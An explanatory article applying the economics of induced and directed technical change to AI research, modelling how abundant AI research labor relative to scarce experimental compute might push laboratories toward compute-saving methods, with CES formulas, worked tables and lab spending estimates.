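# Induced and directed technical change toward compute-saving AI research methods

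## What AI research is made from, and what it means to save compute

Induced technical change is the idea in economics that the prices of inputs to production influence what people invent, as well as how much they produce. The British economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that a rise in the relative price of an input spurs inventions that use less of it. Later economists, notably Daron Acemoglu, built formal models under the name of directed technical change. The classic applications are to farms and factories, but research is also a kind of production, and its inputs have prices too.

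AI research depends mainly on two inputs, cognitive labor and experimental compute. Cognitive labor is the thinking, coding and analysis that go into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Experimental compute is the computing power that researchers use for trial runs. AI systems are starting to supply a good deal of the labor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, the chips of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Computing power cannot grow as quickly, because better hardware depends on years of manufacturing and construction.

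If labor becomes abundant but compute does not, will researchers find methods that need less compute per finding? If they can't, most of those millions of researchers will have to wait for chips.

### One project, from the first idea to the final run

Kyutai, a French laboratory, spent nine months building Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations in real time, and kept the logs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses those logs to account for about 3 million GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip on which laboratories train models).

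A project like this starts with labor. Somebody has the idea that one model could listen and speak at once, sketches a design and writes the code. The first trials require compute, and at Kyutai these were many short runs on a few GPUs. Of the 3,534 runs in the logs, 42 percent took less than one GPU-day each, and together they used very little of the total compute. More labor follows, because somebody has to read the results, find the bug, and decide whether to keep the design. The logs contain 1,472 failed runs. Debugging and failed runs together took almost 14 percent of the compute.

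Runs get larger as the design settles. Thirteen percent of the logged runs account for 89 percent of the logged compute, and the largest 19 account for 30 percent. The largest runs are for pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from a big general collection of data, which for Moshi was 7 million hours of audio. People still assess samples at this stage, and producing those samples took about a quarter of the evaluation compute. In total, design and tuning took 71 percent of the compute, safety analyses and ablations (runs that remove or change one component to find out whether it mattered) took 11 percent, and training the final models took less than 4 percent.

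The balance depends on how much the researchers already know. Moshi contains a fairly standard language model, and for that part the whole effort used about 6.5 times as much compute as the final run. For the main speech model, where Kyutai was trying something new, it used about 40 times as much. Olmo 3, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows a similar pattern. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the main 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, worth $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The team ran each of the later training stages several times with different settings because, it says, theory for these stages is less developed, so good settings have to come from experiments.

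Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million GPU-hours across the whole Olmo 3 effort, 82.2 percent of them for development. The pattern is similar at commercial laboratories. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax, with wide error bars. The remainder is an upper bound on experimental compute, since it also covers synthetic data and unreleased models. Even so, there is a lot of compute to save before any final run begins.

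There is little data on how much laboratories spend on research labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists how laboratories divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems as one of the biggest unknowns in the field.

### How far labor can replace compute

Economists measure how readily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that a cost-minimizing firm uses when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose the price of labor halves relative to that of compute. With σ = 2, a laboratory will use four times as much labor per GPU-hour. With σ = 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, so its spending on labor will fall relative to its spending on compute. Inputs are called complements when σ is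 below one and substitutes when it is above one.

The usual formula for such a relation is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research. In a common shorthand it reads:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute, L is cognitive labor, F is the effective research effort they produce together, and γ is a weight between zero and one. If compute and labor are complements, ρ is negative. When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

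When compute and labor are complements, adding labor alone can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Suppose both inputs have equal weight (γ = ½) and start at K = L = 1, so that F = 1. If compute stays fixed while labor grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks toward zero because ρ is negative, and the labor term drops out of the brackets. Research effort therefore approaches, but never exceeds, (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(1/|ρ|) times its starting level.

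| ρ | σ | Effort with 10× labor | With 100× labor | With 1,000× labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | none |

The values −0.4 and −0.2 come up often in the debate. The first matches an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests a range between −0.2 and zero for AI research. A small increase in σ, from 0.71 to 0.83, raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 32. But with ten times the labor the two rows give similar results (2.4 and 2.8), so a laboratory that watched its research speed up in the first stage of automation would learn little about where the speed-up ends.

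By the same arithmetic, a given amount of research requires a minimum amount of compute, even with unlimited labor. That minimum is about 18 percent of the original amount at ρ = −0.4 and about 3 percent at ρ = −0.2.

The equal weights were chosen for convenience, and the result is sensitive to them. The general ceiling is (1/s)^(1/|ρ|), where s is the percentage gain in effort at the starting point from one percent more compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that s equals compute's share of spending for a firm that minimizes its costs. They also cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the other two thirds, the ceilings would be 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. These figures are only illustrative, because the estimate covers whole models and not just experiments, but they suggest that the equal-weight ceilings of 5.7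 and 32 may be too high.

It also matters what the ceiling limits. Whitfill and Wu put F inside an equation for progress:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a scaling factor, and φ (phi) is the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones. λ (lambda), which is at most one, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's efforts when they work in parallel. For a given stock of discoveries, the ceiling therefore caps the speed of progress, not how good the algorithms can eventually become. With λ = 0.5, a cap of 5.7 on effort becomes a cap of 2.4 on speed.

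There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the formula. Forethought points out that economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude, a range over which nobody has tested the CES form. Forethought also gives a toy counterexample to the ceiling, in which a limitless supply of AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so replace the experiment altogether. This works in theory, but in practice those researchers would themselves run on chips and so would need inference compute (the computing power that runs trained systems). *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that CES is static, because it describes how this year's inputs combine into this year's output and leaves out the discoveries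 that make next year's compute more productive.

### Augmenting, saving and biased

This last objection calls for more careful vocabulary, because "making compute go further" can mean at least three things. To pull them apart, give each input in the formula its own productivity term:

F = [γ(a_K × K)^ρ + (1 − γ)(a_L × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Progress is compute-augmenting if it raises a_K, so that each unit of compute counts as more units in research. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If better scheduling doubled the useful work from every GPU-hour, a_K would double, and so would the ceiling, which is a multiple of effective compute. Raising a_L doesn't change the ceiling, because it only multiplies an input that already goes to infinity.

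A change is "compute-saving" if the same finding then takes less experimental compute. The better scheduling would qualify, because the same staff would need only half the GPU-hours. But a laboratory can also save compute without any progress in a_K. If researchers spent an extra week checking code before each launch, they would avoid some failed runs like those Kyutai logged, replacing compute with labor at the existing level of knowledge. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a laboratory with twice the labor can do the same research with 42 percent less compute.

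A new technique is biased toward labor if it raises the marginal product of labor (the extra output from one more unit of labor) relative to the marginal product of compute. Older economic writing makes this harder to follow because it usually uses "labor-saving" to mean biased against labor rather than requiring fewer hours of work.

The direction of the bias can come as a surprise. From the formula above, the ratio of the two marginal products is:

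MP_L / MP_K = [(1 − γ)/γ] × (a_L/a_K)^ρ × (K/L)^(1−ρ)

If ρ is negative, a higher a_K increases the middle term and so the ratio. Compute-augmenting progress therefore raises the marginal product of labor relative to that of compute whenever the two inputs are complements. Doubling a_K raises it by 32 percent at ρ = −0.4 and by 15 percent at ρ = −0.2. If prices stayed the same, a laboratory with ρ = −0.4 would respond to the doubling by using about 22 percent more labor per GPU-hour.

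Suppose, as an extreme case, that every finding takes exactly one idea and one test run, that neither can substitute for the other, and that a laboratory has just enough of each. If the effective supply of test runs then doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many tests as it has ideas. An additional GPU would produce no more findings, while an additional idea would produce one. When ideas and test runs are weaker complements, the effect is in the same direction but smaller.

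The effect reverses when labor and compute are substitutes. At σ = 2, doubling a_K lowers the relative marginal product of labor by 29 percent, and a laboratory facing unchanged prices would shift toward compute. The bias therefore depends on σ and not only on the technique, so the same scheduling software can favor labor in one laboratory and compute in another.

### Saving compute in research and saving it in the product

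AI research produces AI models, and much of what researchers discover is itself a way to save compute. These discoveries are easy to confuse with research methods that save compute. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

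These discoveries are compute-saving algorithms. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, which found improvements that cut the training time of a large language model by 1 percent. A compute-saving research method instead reduces the compute needed to test ideas. For example, if a team learns to predict from a run at a thousandth of full size whether an idea will work at full size, it can test the idea with less compute, but training a full-size model takes as much compute as before.

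Why doesn't the first kind of advance bring the second along with it? Whitfill and Wu have a version of their model in which the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, that is, tests informative about the largest models:

E = x × K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute for training the firm's own models, and x is the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs. If the two amounts of compute are equal and x is 1, the firm can run one full-size experiment. If runs at a thousandth of the size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the firm can run a thousand of them. A better training algorithm makes both kinds of compute more effective in the same proportion, so neither their ratio nor E changes. If the firm uses the savings to train a more capable model, its experiments become more demanding too.

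There is some evidence that the two advances do not always occur together. Algorithms became far more efficient in the years before Olmo 3, yet Morrison and colleagues found that development's share of compute had risen to 82 percent, from about 50 percent in their earlier study of the institute's models. They attribute the rise to new training stages, each with its own round of experiments. The savings can also depend on scale, and researchers try out most of their ideas at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others that puts algorithmic progress in pre-training at 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 times a year at small scale.

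Forethought argues that the input skeptics treat as fixed in fact grows, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at any fixed level of capability. Skeptics can reply that only near-frontier experiments count. Forethought answers that the world's capacity for those has shrunk over the past ten years, as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet progress did not slow down. This is evidence against a strict need for large experiments, but it is weaker than it seems, because the number of researchers grew rapidly for much of that time and their added labor may have replaced some of the compute needed for such experiments.

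Chan and colleagues consider the matter unsettled. They write that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, but can already extrapolate from very small runs and might get better at it. Better extrapolation would raise x in the equation. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant because they assume that AI systems extrapolate no better than people do. If a large supply of automated researchers made x grow instead, a laboratory could run more informative experiments without buying more chips.

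## How automated researchers change the price of labor relative to compute

An automated researcher runs on chips, so its work uses compute that could have gone to experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its median researcher uses more than $600 a day of inference for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own. That figure uses API prices, which are what outside developers pay. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate in the Olmo 3 accounts, $600 would rent 300 chip-hours. The agents probably use less than that, because API prices include a profit margin. But even 150 chip-hours would be enough for six of the small runs, of less than one GPU-day each, that make up much of Kyutai's log.

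Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from early 2025, argues that laboratories should run zero copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of the best people. The essay says laboratories already have more ideas than they can test, so the copies would take chips away from experiments and add nothing. As evidence, it quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that the company's Gemini program would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute.

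Under that guess, extra labor could still speed up research. If ten times the compute brings only five times the speed, the reason may be a shortage of people's time, though duplicated experiments would have the same effect. Running zero copies is right only if an extra hour of labor is worth nothing. Otherwise, the laboratory has to decide how many chips to give up for that hour.

### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

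Suppose a laboratory has C chip-hours a month and no human staff. It uses K of them for experiments and the rest to run AI researchers. If one chip-hour of inference supplies e hours of labor, then

K + L/e = C

An hour of AI labor therefore takes 1/e chip-hours. If w is the price of an hour of this labor and r is the price of a chip-hour, then w/r = 1/e, which doesn't depend on r. If r doubles, AI labor and experiments both cost twice as much, so their relative price stays the same. With human staff, by contrast, cheaper chips make labor more expensive relative to compute.

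Moving one chip-hour from experiments to AI researchers gains e × MP_L and loses MP_K. The laboratory has the best split when the gain equals the loss, which means MP_L/MP_K = w/r. Substituting the marginal products of the CES function, with both productivity terms set to one, and using 1 − ρ = 1/σ gives the input mix:

L/K = [(1 − γ)/γ]^σ × (w/r)^(−σ)

Multiplying both sides by w/r gives the ratio of spending on labor to spending on experiments:

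wL/(rK) = [(1 − γ)/γ]^σ × (w/r)^(1−σ)

In this laboratory, the spending ratio is the number of chips running AI researchers divided by the number running experiments. When σ is below one, the exponent 1 − σ is positive, so when labor gets cheaper, a smaller share of the chips runs AI researchers.

If σ = 0.7 and labor becomes a hundred times cheaper, the ratio of labor to experiments rises by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25, while the ratio of spending on labor to spending on experiments falls by a factor of 100^0.3, or about four. The table shows the result for several values of σ, assuming a laboratory that starts with its chips split evenly between labor and experiments.

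| σ | Labor per unit of experimental compute | Spending on labor relative to experiments | Share of chips running AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | one tenth | 9% |
| 0.7 | 25 times | one quarter | 20% |
| 1 | 100 times | unchanged | 50% |
| 1.3 | 400 times | four times | 80% |

At σ = 0.7, the laboratory ends up with 40 times as much labor and 60 percent more experimental compute, which raises its research effort to 4.8 times the starting level. If it had kept the even split of chips, effort would have risen to only 3.7 times that level. Cheap labor therefore helps partly by freeing chips for experiments, but this gain is limited because experiments can at most take over the other half of the chips. Even with free labor, research effort in this example would level off at about ten times its starting level. All these figures assume fixed research methods, although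 labor this cheap would also be a reason to invent methods that use more of it.

### How cheap labor can get

A hundredfold fall in the price of research labor would be hard to achieve while people still do part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models research labor as a large set of complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, and assumes AI can do a share α of them. Even if AI labor were free and unlimited, a staff of fixed size could then produce only (1 − α)^(−1/0.39) times as much as before, or about six times as much when AI can do half the tasks. For labor as a whole to become a hundred times cheaper, AI would have to be able to do at least 83 percent or so of the tasks, even if its labor were free.

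The price of tasks AI can already do falls as models become more efficient. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the cheapest of three new models scored 41.9 percent on the company's own index of AI research tasks, against 41.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5. On office work, OpenAI estimates that the cheapest model nearly matches GPT-5.5's best results at less than half the cost. OpenAI was testing products it sells, but the results show how the same work can get cheaper within one generation of models.

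Hardware can also lower the price of AI labor relative to compute. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the research institute Epoch AI, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work. If experiments depend mainly on raw compute, AI labor became cheaper relative to experiments even without better models.

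Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on model scale and what the estimates count. At those rates, a hundredfold fall in cost would take two to eleven years. However, most of this evidence concerns the compute needed to train a model, and the cost of running one may fall at a different pace.

### What laboratories spend now

Epoch AI estimated that in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other development work. It based the estimate on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which put the year's training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion. The $1 billion was only one year's share, because the cost of research compute was spread over several years for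 accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total.

Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to serving customers, not counting what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products. That is far from Inference Magazine's guess that a laboratory spends about 60 percent of its compute on customers and 10 percent on experiments. Epoch AI's estimate is rough because the documents behind it date from September 2024, which makes the last three months of the year a projection, and because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

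Salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, a smaller share than compute. Inference Magazine estimates that a researcher earns between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year, and that owning 100,000 chips costs roughly $1.6 billion a year. At those rates, employing a researcher at $1 million a year costs about as much as owning 60 chips for a year.

By the summer of 2026, AI labor had become a sizeable expense. The heaviest users among OpenAI's research staff, those at or above the 90th percentile, each use more than $7,000 of tokens a day (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). The median is $600, so the average must be at least $940 per researcher per day, or about $235,000 over 250 working days. At API prices, agents therefore already cost as much as a modest research salary. OpenAI also counts 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running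 time for every human workday, up from less than one before June, though an hour of agent time may not produce the same amount of research as an hour of human work.

OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's daily spending rising from near zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, spending on AI labor rose because the AI got better.

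### Why a rising inference share does not settle the question

In its July announcement, OpenAI stated that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Its internal token use by agents grew about 22-fold over the same period. Either each token took more compute than before, or the two measures cover different groups of staff. OpenAI gives no starting level, but a share that grew 100-fold must have started at or below 1 percent. The company cautions that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite the rise as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, but in their own calculations they assume that spending on inference is still low compared with salaries and experiments.

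At OpenAI, AI systems are taking over work that people used to do, so part of what the company used to pay in salaries now appears as compute. This makes the figure an unreliable estimate of σ. AI labor became cheaper or better and its share of compute went up, as the table shows for σ above one, but the table describes a laboratory whose labor is already all automated.

In a made-up example, a laboratory spends $300 million a year, $100 million on salaries and $200 million on research compute. AI researchers use 0.2 percent of the compute and experiments use the rest. Then AI takes over all of the labor at a tenth of the cost. With σ = 0.7, the ratio of labor spending to experiment spending should fall by half, from about 0.5 to 0.25. If the whole budget now goes to chips, the laboratory spends about $60 million on AI researchers and $240 million on experiments. Inference's share of research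 compute rises 100-fold, from 0.2 percent to 20 percent, even though total spending on labor falls by 40 percent.

With σ = 1.3, the share would have risen to 50 percent instead. Inference grows enormously in both cases because it starts near zero. The two cases move in opposite directions only after the handover is complete. If labor then became another ten times cheaper, the inference share would fall from 20 to 11 percent at σ = 0.7 but rise from 50 to 67 percent at σ = 1.3.

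Learning about σ during the handover would require adding salaries to inference spending, comparing the total with spending on experiments, and knowing how far the price of a given amount of research work had fallen. It would also help to know whether the laboratory had weighed the alternatives, because staff who get a new tool without a budget limit may keep using it well after the money would be better spent on another experiment. Cunningham and colleagues note that when a firm does not minimize costs, its spending shares still reflect what it believes each input is worth. Those beliefs may change from month to month in a company that is only just learning what agents can do.

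### How scarce compute is

Compute is scarce only relative to labor, and the supply of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In a later analysis, it found that growth in the capacity added each quarter slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. Some developers are expanding faster. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple its 2025 budget.

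When people did all the research, labor grew roughly as fast as compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. Agents have ended that rough balance. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents quadrupled between June and late August 2026. The world's computing capacity would have grown by less than a third in that time, at a rate of 3.3-fold a year.

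More chips will not restore the old balance by themselves, because each new chip can run either an experiment or an AI researcher. C does not appear in the formula for L/K above, so doubling the chips doubles both inputs, and the ratio changes only if the amount of labor per chip-hour changes. The outcome could differ if the two uses needed different hardware. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that a compute crunch was probably near, particularly for the long-context work that agents do, in which a model has to process a lot of text at once. A shortage concentrated there would make AI labor more expensive relative to experiments.

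Most of the numbers needed to follow this shift are not public. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. Laboratories publish headcounts but do not separate researchers from other staff, and they do not say what their experimental compute is for. There is also no suitable price index for converting spending into quantities, because chip prices fall quickly while wages do not. Denain and Wu got their best figures from the stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai, and they expect more data if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. OpenAI has published how fast coding inference's share of research compute grew but not the share itself, so outsiders cannot work out how it divides its chips between AI researchers and experiments.

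## Why cheap labor would steer innovation, and in which direction

When labor becomes cheap, a laboratory can use more of it in its existing methods or look for new ones. Hicks (1932) treated both as forms of substitution in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, the chapter of his book on wages that introduced the elasticity of substitution. Firms can make more of the products that need a lot of the cheap input, adopt known methods that were previously unprofitable, or search for new methods that use more of the cheap input and less of the expensive one. An AI laboratory with plenty of labor could likewise move to questions that need few experiments, start checking every line of code before a launch, or look for ways to learn more from each run.

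Hicks argued that most inventions of his time seemed to save labor because capital had long been growing faster than labor. This made labor relatively expensive, which gave what he called "a spur to invention". He also considered whether people noticed labor-saving inventions more because they caused more conflict, and whether the mechanical and physical sciences that industry relied on happened to favor machinery. He thought neither explanation was enough, since physics had also produced the wireless, his standard example of an invention that saves capital. In AI research, labor is growing faster than compute, so Hicks's reasoning predicts inventions that save compute.

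### Salter's objection and Kennedy's frontier

The Australian economist Wilfred Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to lower its total costs and has no reason to care which cost it cuts. A laboratory gains as much from saving $1 million on salaries as from saving $1 million on chips, even if chips have become more expensive.

When a laboratory chooses between research projects, the amount each would save depends on how much the laboratory spends on the input it reduces. Salter was right that a dollar saved is worth the same whichever input it comes from, but equally difficult projects can save different amounts. Suppose one project would cut the labor needed for each finding by 10 percent, and an equally difficult one would cut the experimental compute by 10 percent. If the laboratory spends $30 million on labor and $70 million on experimental compute, the labor project saves $3 million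 and the compute project saves $7 million.

The economist Charles Kennedy built a theory on this in 1964. He assumed that firms face an innovation possibility frontier, a limit on how fast they can raise the productivity of one input for any given rate of improvement in the other. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, restates the argument for a CES economy. With labor and compute as the inputs, the frontier is

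g_L = Γ(g_K)

where g_L and g_K are the growth rates of labor's and compute's productivity (a_L and a_K). The function Γ slopes downward, and each additional point of g_K costs more g_L than the last. If s is labor's share of costs, costs fall at the rate

R = s × g_L + (1 − s) × g_K

The firm picks the point on the frontier where R is highest. At that point, raising g_K by one percentage point means giving up (1 − s)/s percentage points of g_L. A smaller labor share therefore shifts effort from raising g_L to raising g_K.

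Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle, g_L² + g_K² = 10², with growth in percent a year. A laboratory that spends equally on labor and experiments would improve both inputs by 7.1 percent a year. If labor then becomes a hundred times cheaper, its share falls from 50 to 20 percent at σ = 0.7, as in the earlier example of a laboratory dividing its chips. The laboratory now does best to improve compute by 9.7 percent a year and labor by 2.4 percent. At σ = 1.3, labor's share rises to 80 percent instead, and the two growth rates swap. So even in Kennedy's theory, Hicks's prediction holds only when the inputs are complements.

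Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps showed in 1965 that the process corrects itself if σ is below one. As compute becomes more productive, its share of costs falls, and the firm returns some of its effort to making labor more productive. The shift toward saving compute would therefore fade unless labor kept getting cheaper. If σ is above one, the input that improves faster takes a growing share of costs, so the firm puts still more effort into improving it.

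Later economists complained that the theory lacked foundations in the behavior of firms. Kennedy's firms hire labor and capital to maximize profit, but they choose whichever technology cuts costs fastest at the moment, and they pay nothing for it. Acemoglu explains that if they also chose technology to maximize profit, no size would be the most profitable. Doubling both inputs doubles output, and doubling their productivity as well doubles it again, so a firm that could choose all of these at fixed prices would always gain by growing. William Nordhaus also objected that nobody had explained where the frontier came from.

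A single laboratory avoids part of this problem because its budget and number of chips are limited. Kennedy's assumption that improvement is free fits a laboratory less well.

### The price effect and the market-size effect

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) models inventors as responding to profit, with two forces determining what they work on. The price effect favors technology for scarce inputs, and the market-size effect favors technology for abundant ones.

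The model has two intermediate goods. In AI research, these could be analyses, which need labor L, and test results, which need experimental compute K. Each good also needs its own tools, such as debugging software for researchers or scheduling software for chips. The number of kinds of tools that work with labor, N_L, plays the same role as a_L, and the number that work with compute, N_K, plays the same role as a_K. Final output combines the two goods with an elasticity of substitution ε.

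A separate company invents each tool and is its only seller. The annual profit from a labor tool is

π_L = β × p_L^(1/β) × L

where p_L is the price of analyses and β (beta), a number between zero and one, is the share of the revenue from analyses that goes to labor, while tools get the rest. Profit rises in proportion to L because twice as many researchers need twice as many copies. It rises with p_L because, when analyses sell for more, it pays to give each researcher more tools. The formula for compute tools is the same, with p_K as the price of test results.

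In a steady state, an invention is worth its annual profit divided by the interest rate. Writing V_L and V_K for the values of a new labor tool and a new compute tool, and dividing one by the other, gives

V_L/V_K = (p_L/p_K)^(1/β) × (L/K)

The first term on the right is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. If labor becomes abundant, the two effects work against each other, because the market for labor tools grows but analyses become plentiful and their price falls.

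To see which effect is larger, replace the prices with the quantities that determine them. The price term is proportional to [(N_L × L)/(N_K × K)]^(−1/σ), where σ = 1 + β(ε − 1) is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Therefore, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to",

V_L/V_K ∝ (N_L/N_K)^(−1/σ) × (L/K)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is below one, the exponent on L/K is negative, so additional labor makes labor tools less rewarding relative to compute tools. If σ is above one, it makes them more rewarding. Inventors move toward the better reward, and as they add tools of that kind, the reward shrinks. If the cost of a new tool stays constant, they stop when

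N_L/N_K ∝ (L/K)^(σ − 1)

The table follows these steps for a hundredfold increase in labor with compute unchanged.

| σ | Price term | Market-size term | Relative reward for labor tools | N_L/N_K after adjustment | Effect of the new tools on MP_L/MP_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | ÷ 720 | × 100 | × 0.14 | × 0.25 | × 1.8 |
| 1 | ÷ 100 | × 100 | unchanged | unchanged | none |
| 1.3 | ÷ 35 | × 100 | × 2.9 | × 4.0 | × 1.4 |

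Kennedy's theory reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, show that the relative reward can also be written in terms of the two goods' shares of income, which guided Kennedy's firms.

Acemoglu added the market-size effect to explain a puzzle about wages. In the 1980s and 1990s, skilled workers became more numerous relative to unskilled workers, yet their pay advantage grew. The explanation, as Hémous and Olsen recount it, assumes that the two groups are substitutes. A larger number of skilled workers then means a bigger market for new technology that they use, and that technology raises the demand for them. Whether AI researchers and experiments are also substitutes is an open question.

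### Two kinds of bias toward labor

If labor and compute are complements, the price effect outweighs the market-size effect, and abundant labor shifts effort toward compute-augmenting methods, such as better scheduling or learning more from small runs. If they are substitutes, the reverse holds, and effort shifts toward making AI researchers more productive.

Both responses raise the marginal product of labor relative to that of compute, as the last column of the table shows. Compute-augmenting progress has this effect when the inputs are complements, and labor-augmenting progress has it when they are substitutes. If L/K rises by a factor of x, the new tools multiply the ratio of labor's marginal product to compute's by x raised to the power (σ − 1)²/σ, an exponent that can't be negative.

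Researchers learn to get more from a chip-hour of experiments only when labor and compute are complements. When they are substitutes, a test takes as much compute as before, and the laboratory saves compute only where more thinking makes a test unnecessary. Both responses would count as compute-saving in Hicks's older usage.

The predicted shift is fairly small for the values of σ that Forethought considers likely, between 0.83 and 1. A hundred times as much labor would raise N_K/N_L by a factor of 2.2 if σ is 0.83, and not at all if σ is 1. This ratio measures only the balance between the two kinds of tools. Progress on both could speed up if more labor is available to invent them.

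The new tools also offset little of labor's loss of value. With σ = 0.7 and unchanged methods, a hundredfold increase in labor lowers its marginal product relative to compute's by a factor of 720. After the tools have adjusted, the factor is still about 400, though this smaller fall means that labor can replace compute more easily in the long run.

The response is weaker still if improvements of one kind get harder to find as researchers make more of them. *Equilibrium Bias of Technology* (Acemoglu 2007) generalized the result for technologies that each augment one input. If the cost of reaching a productivity level A is proportional to A^(1+δ), where δ (delta) measures how quickly the cost rises, the exponent σ − 1 becomes (σ − 1)/(1 + σδ). At σ = 0.7 and δ = 1, a hundredfold increase in labor raises compute's relative productivity by a factor of 2.3 instead of four. The formula leaves out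 that costs can also depend on past research.

### A laboratory that develops its own methods

AI laboratories develop many of their research methods themselves and use them internally. Within a laboratory, analyses and test results therefore have shadow prices rather than the market prices p_L and p_K. A shadow price is what one more unit of something would be worth to the laboratory, whether or not it has a market price.

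These are enough to bring back both effects. If a new method makes every chip-hour of experiments 1 percent more productive, the laboratory gains as much as if it had 1 percent more experimental compute, which is 0.01 × K × MP_K. A 1 percent improvement in labor is worth 0.01 × L × MP_L. The relative gain is therefore

(L × MP_L)/(K × MP_K)

The ratio L/K acts as the market size, because a method is worth more when it applies to more hours, and MP_L/MP_K acts as the price. With a CES function and fixed methods, their product is proportional to (L/K)^((σ − 1)/σ), as the rewards were in the market with tool companies.

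In a fully automated laboratory, the incentive to favor one kind of method over another changes only when a chip-hour can supply more research labor. A higher price for chips doesn't change the relative price of labor and experiments, because both run on chips. In a factory, by contrast, a higher price for machines makes them more expensive relative to labor.

AI companies also sell the AI labor they use in research. An improvement that helps an agent write better code earns money from every customer who writes software, while a better way to run training experiments is useful mainly to the company itself and a few competitors. The market for labor-augmenting progress is therefore much larger than the company's own research, which could keep companies focused on such progress even if labor and compute are complements in research. Better agents would partly offset this effect, because they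 increase the effective supply of labor and so make compute-saving methods more valuable within the company.

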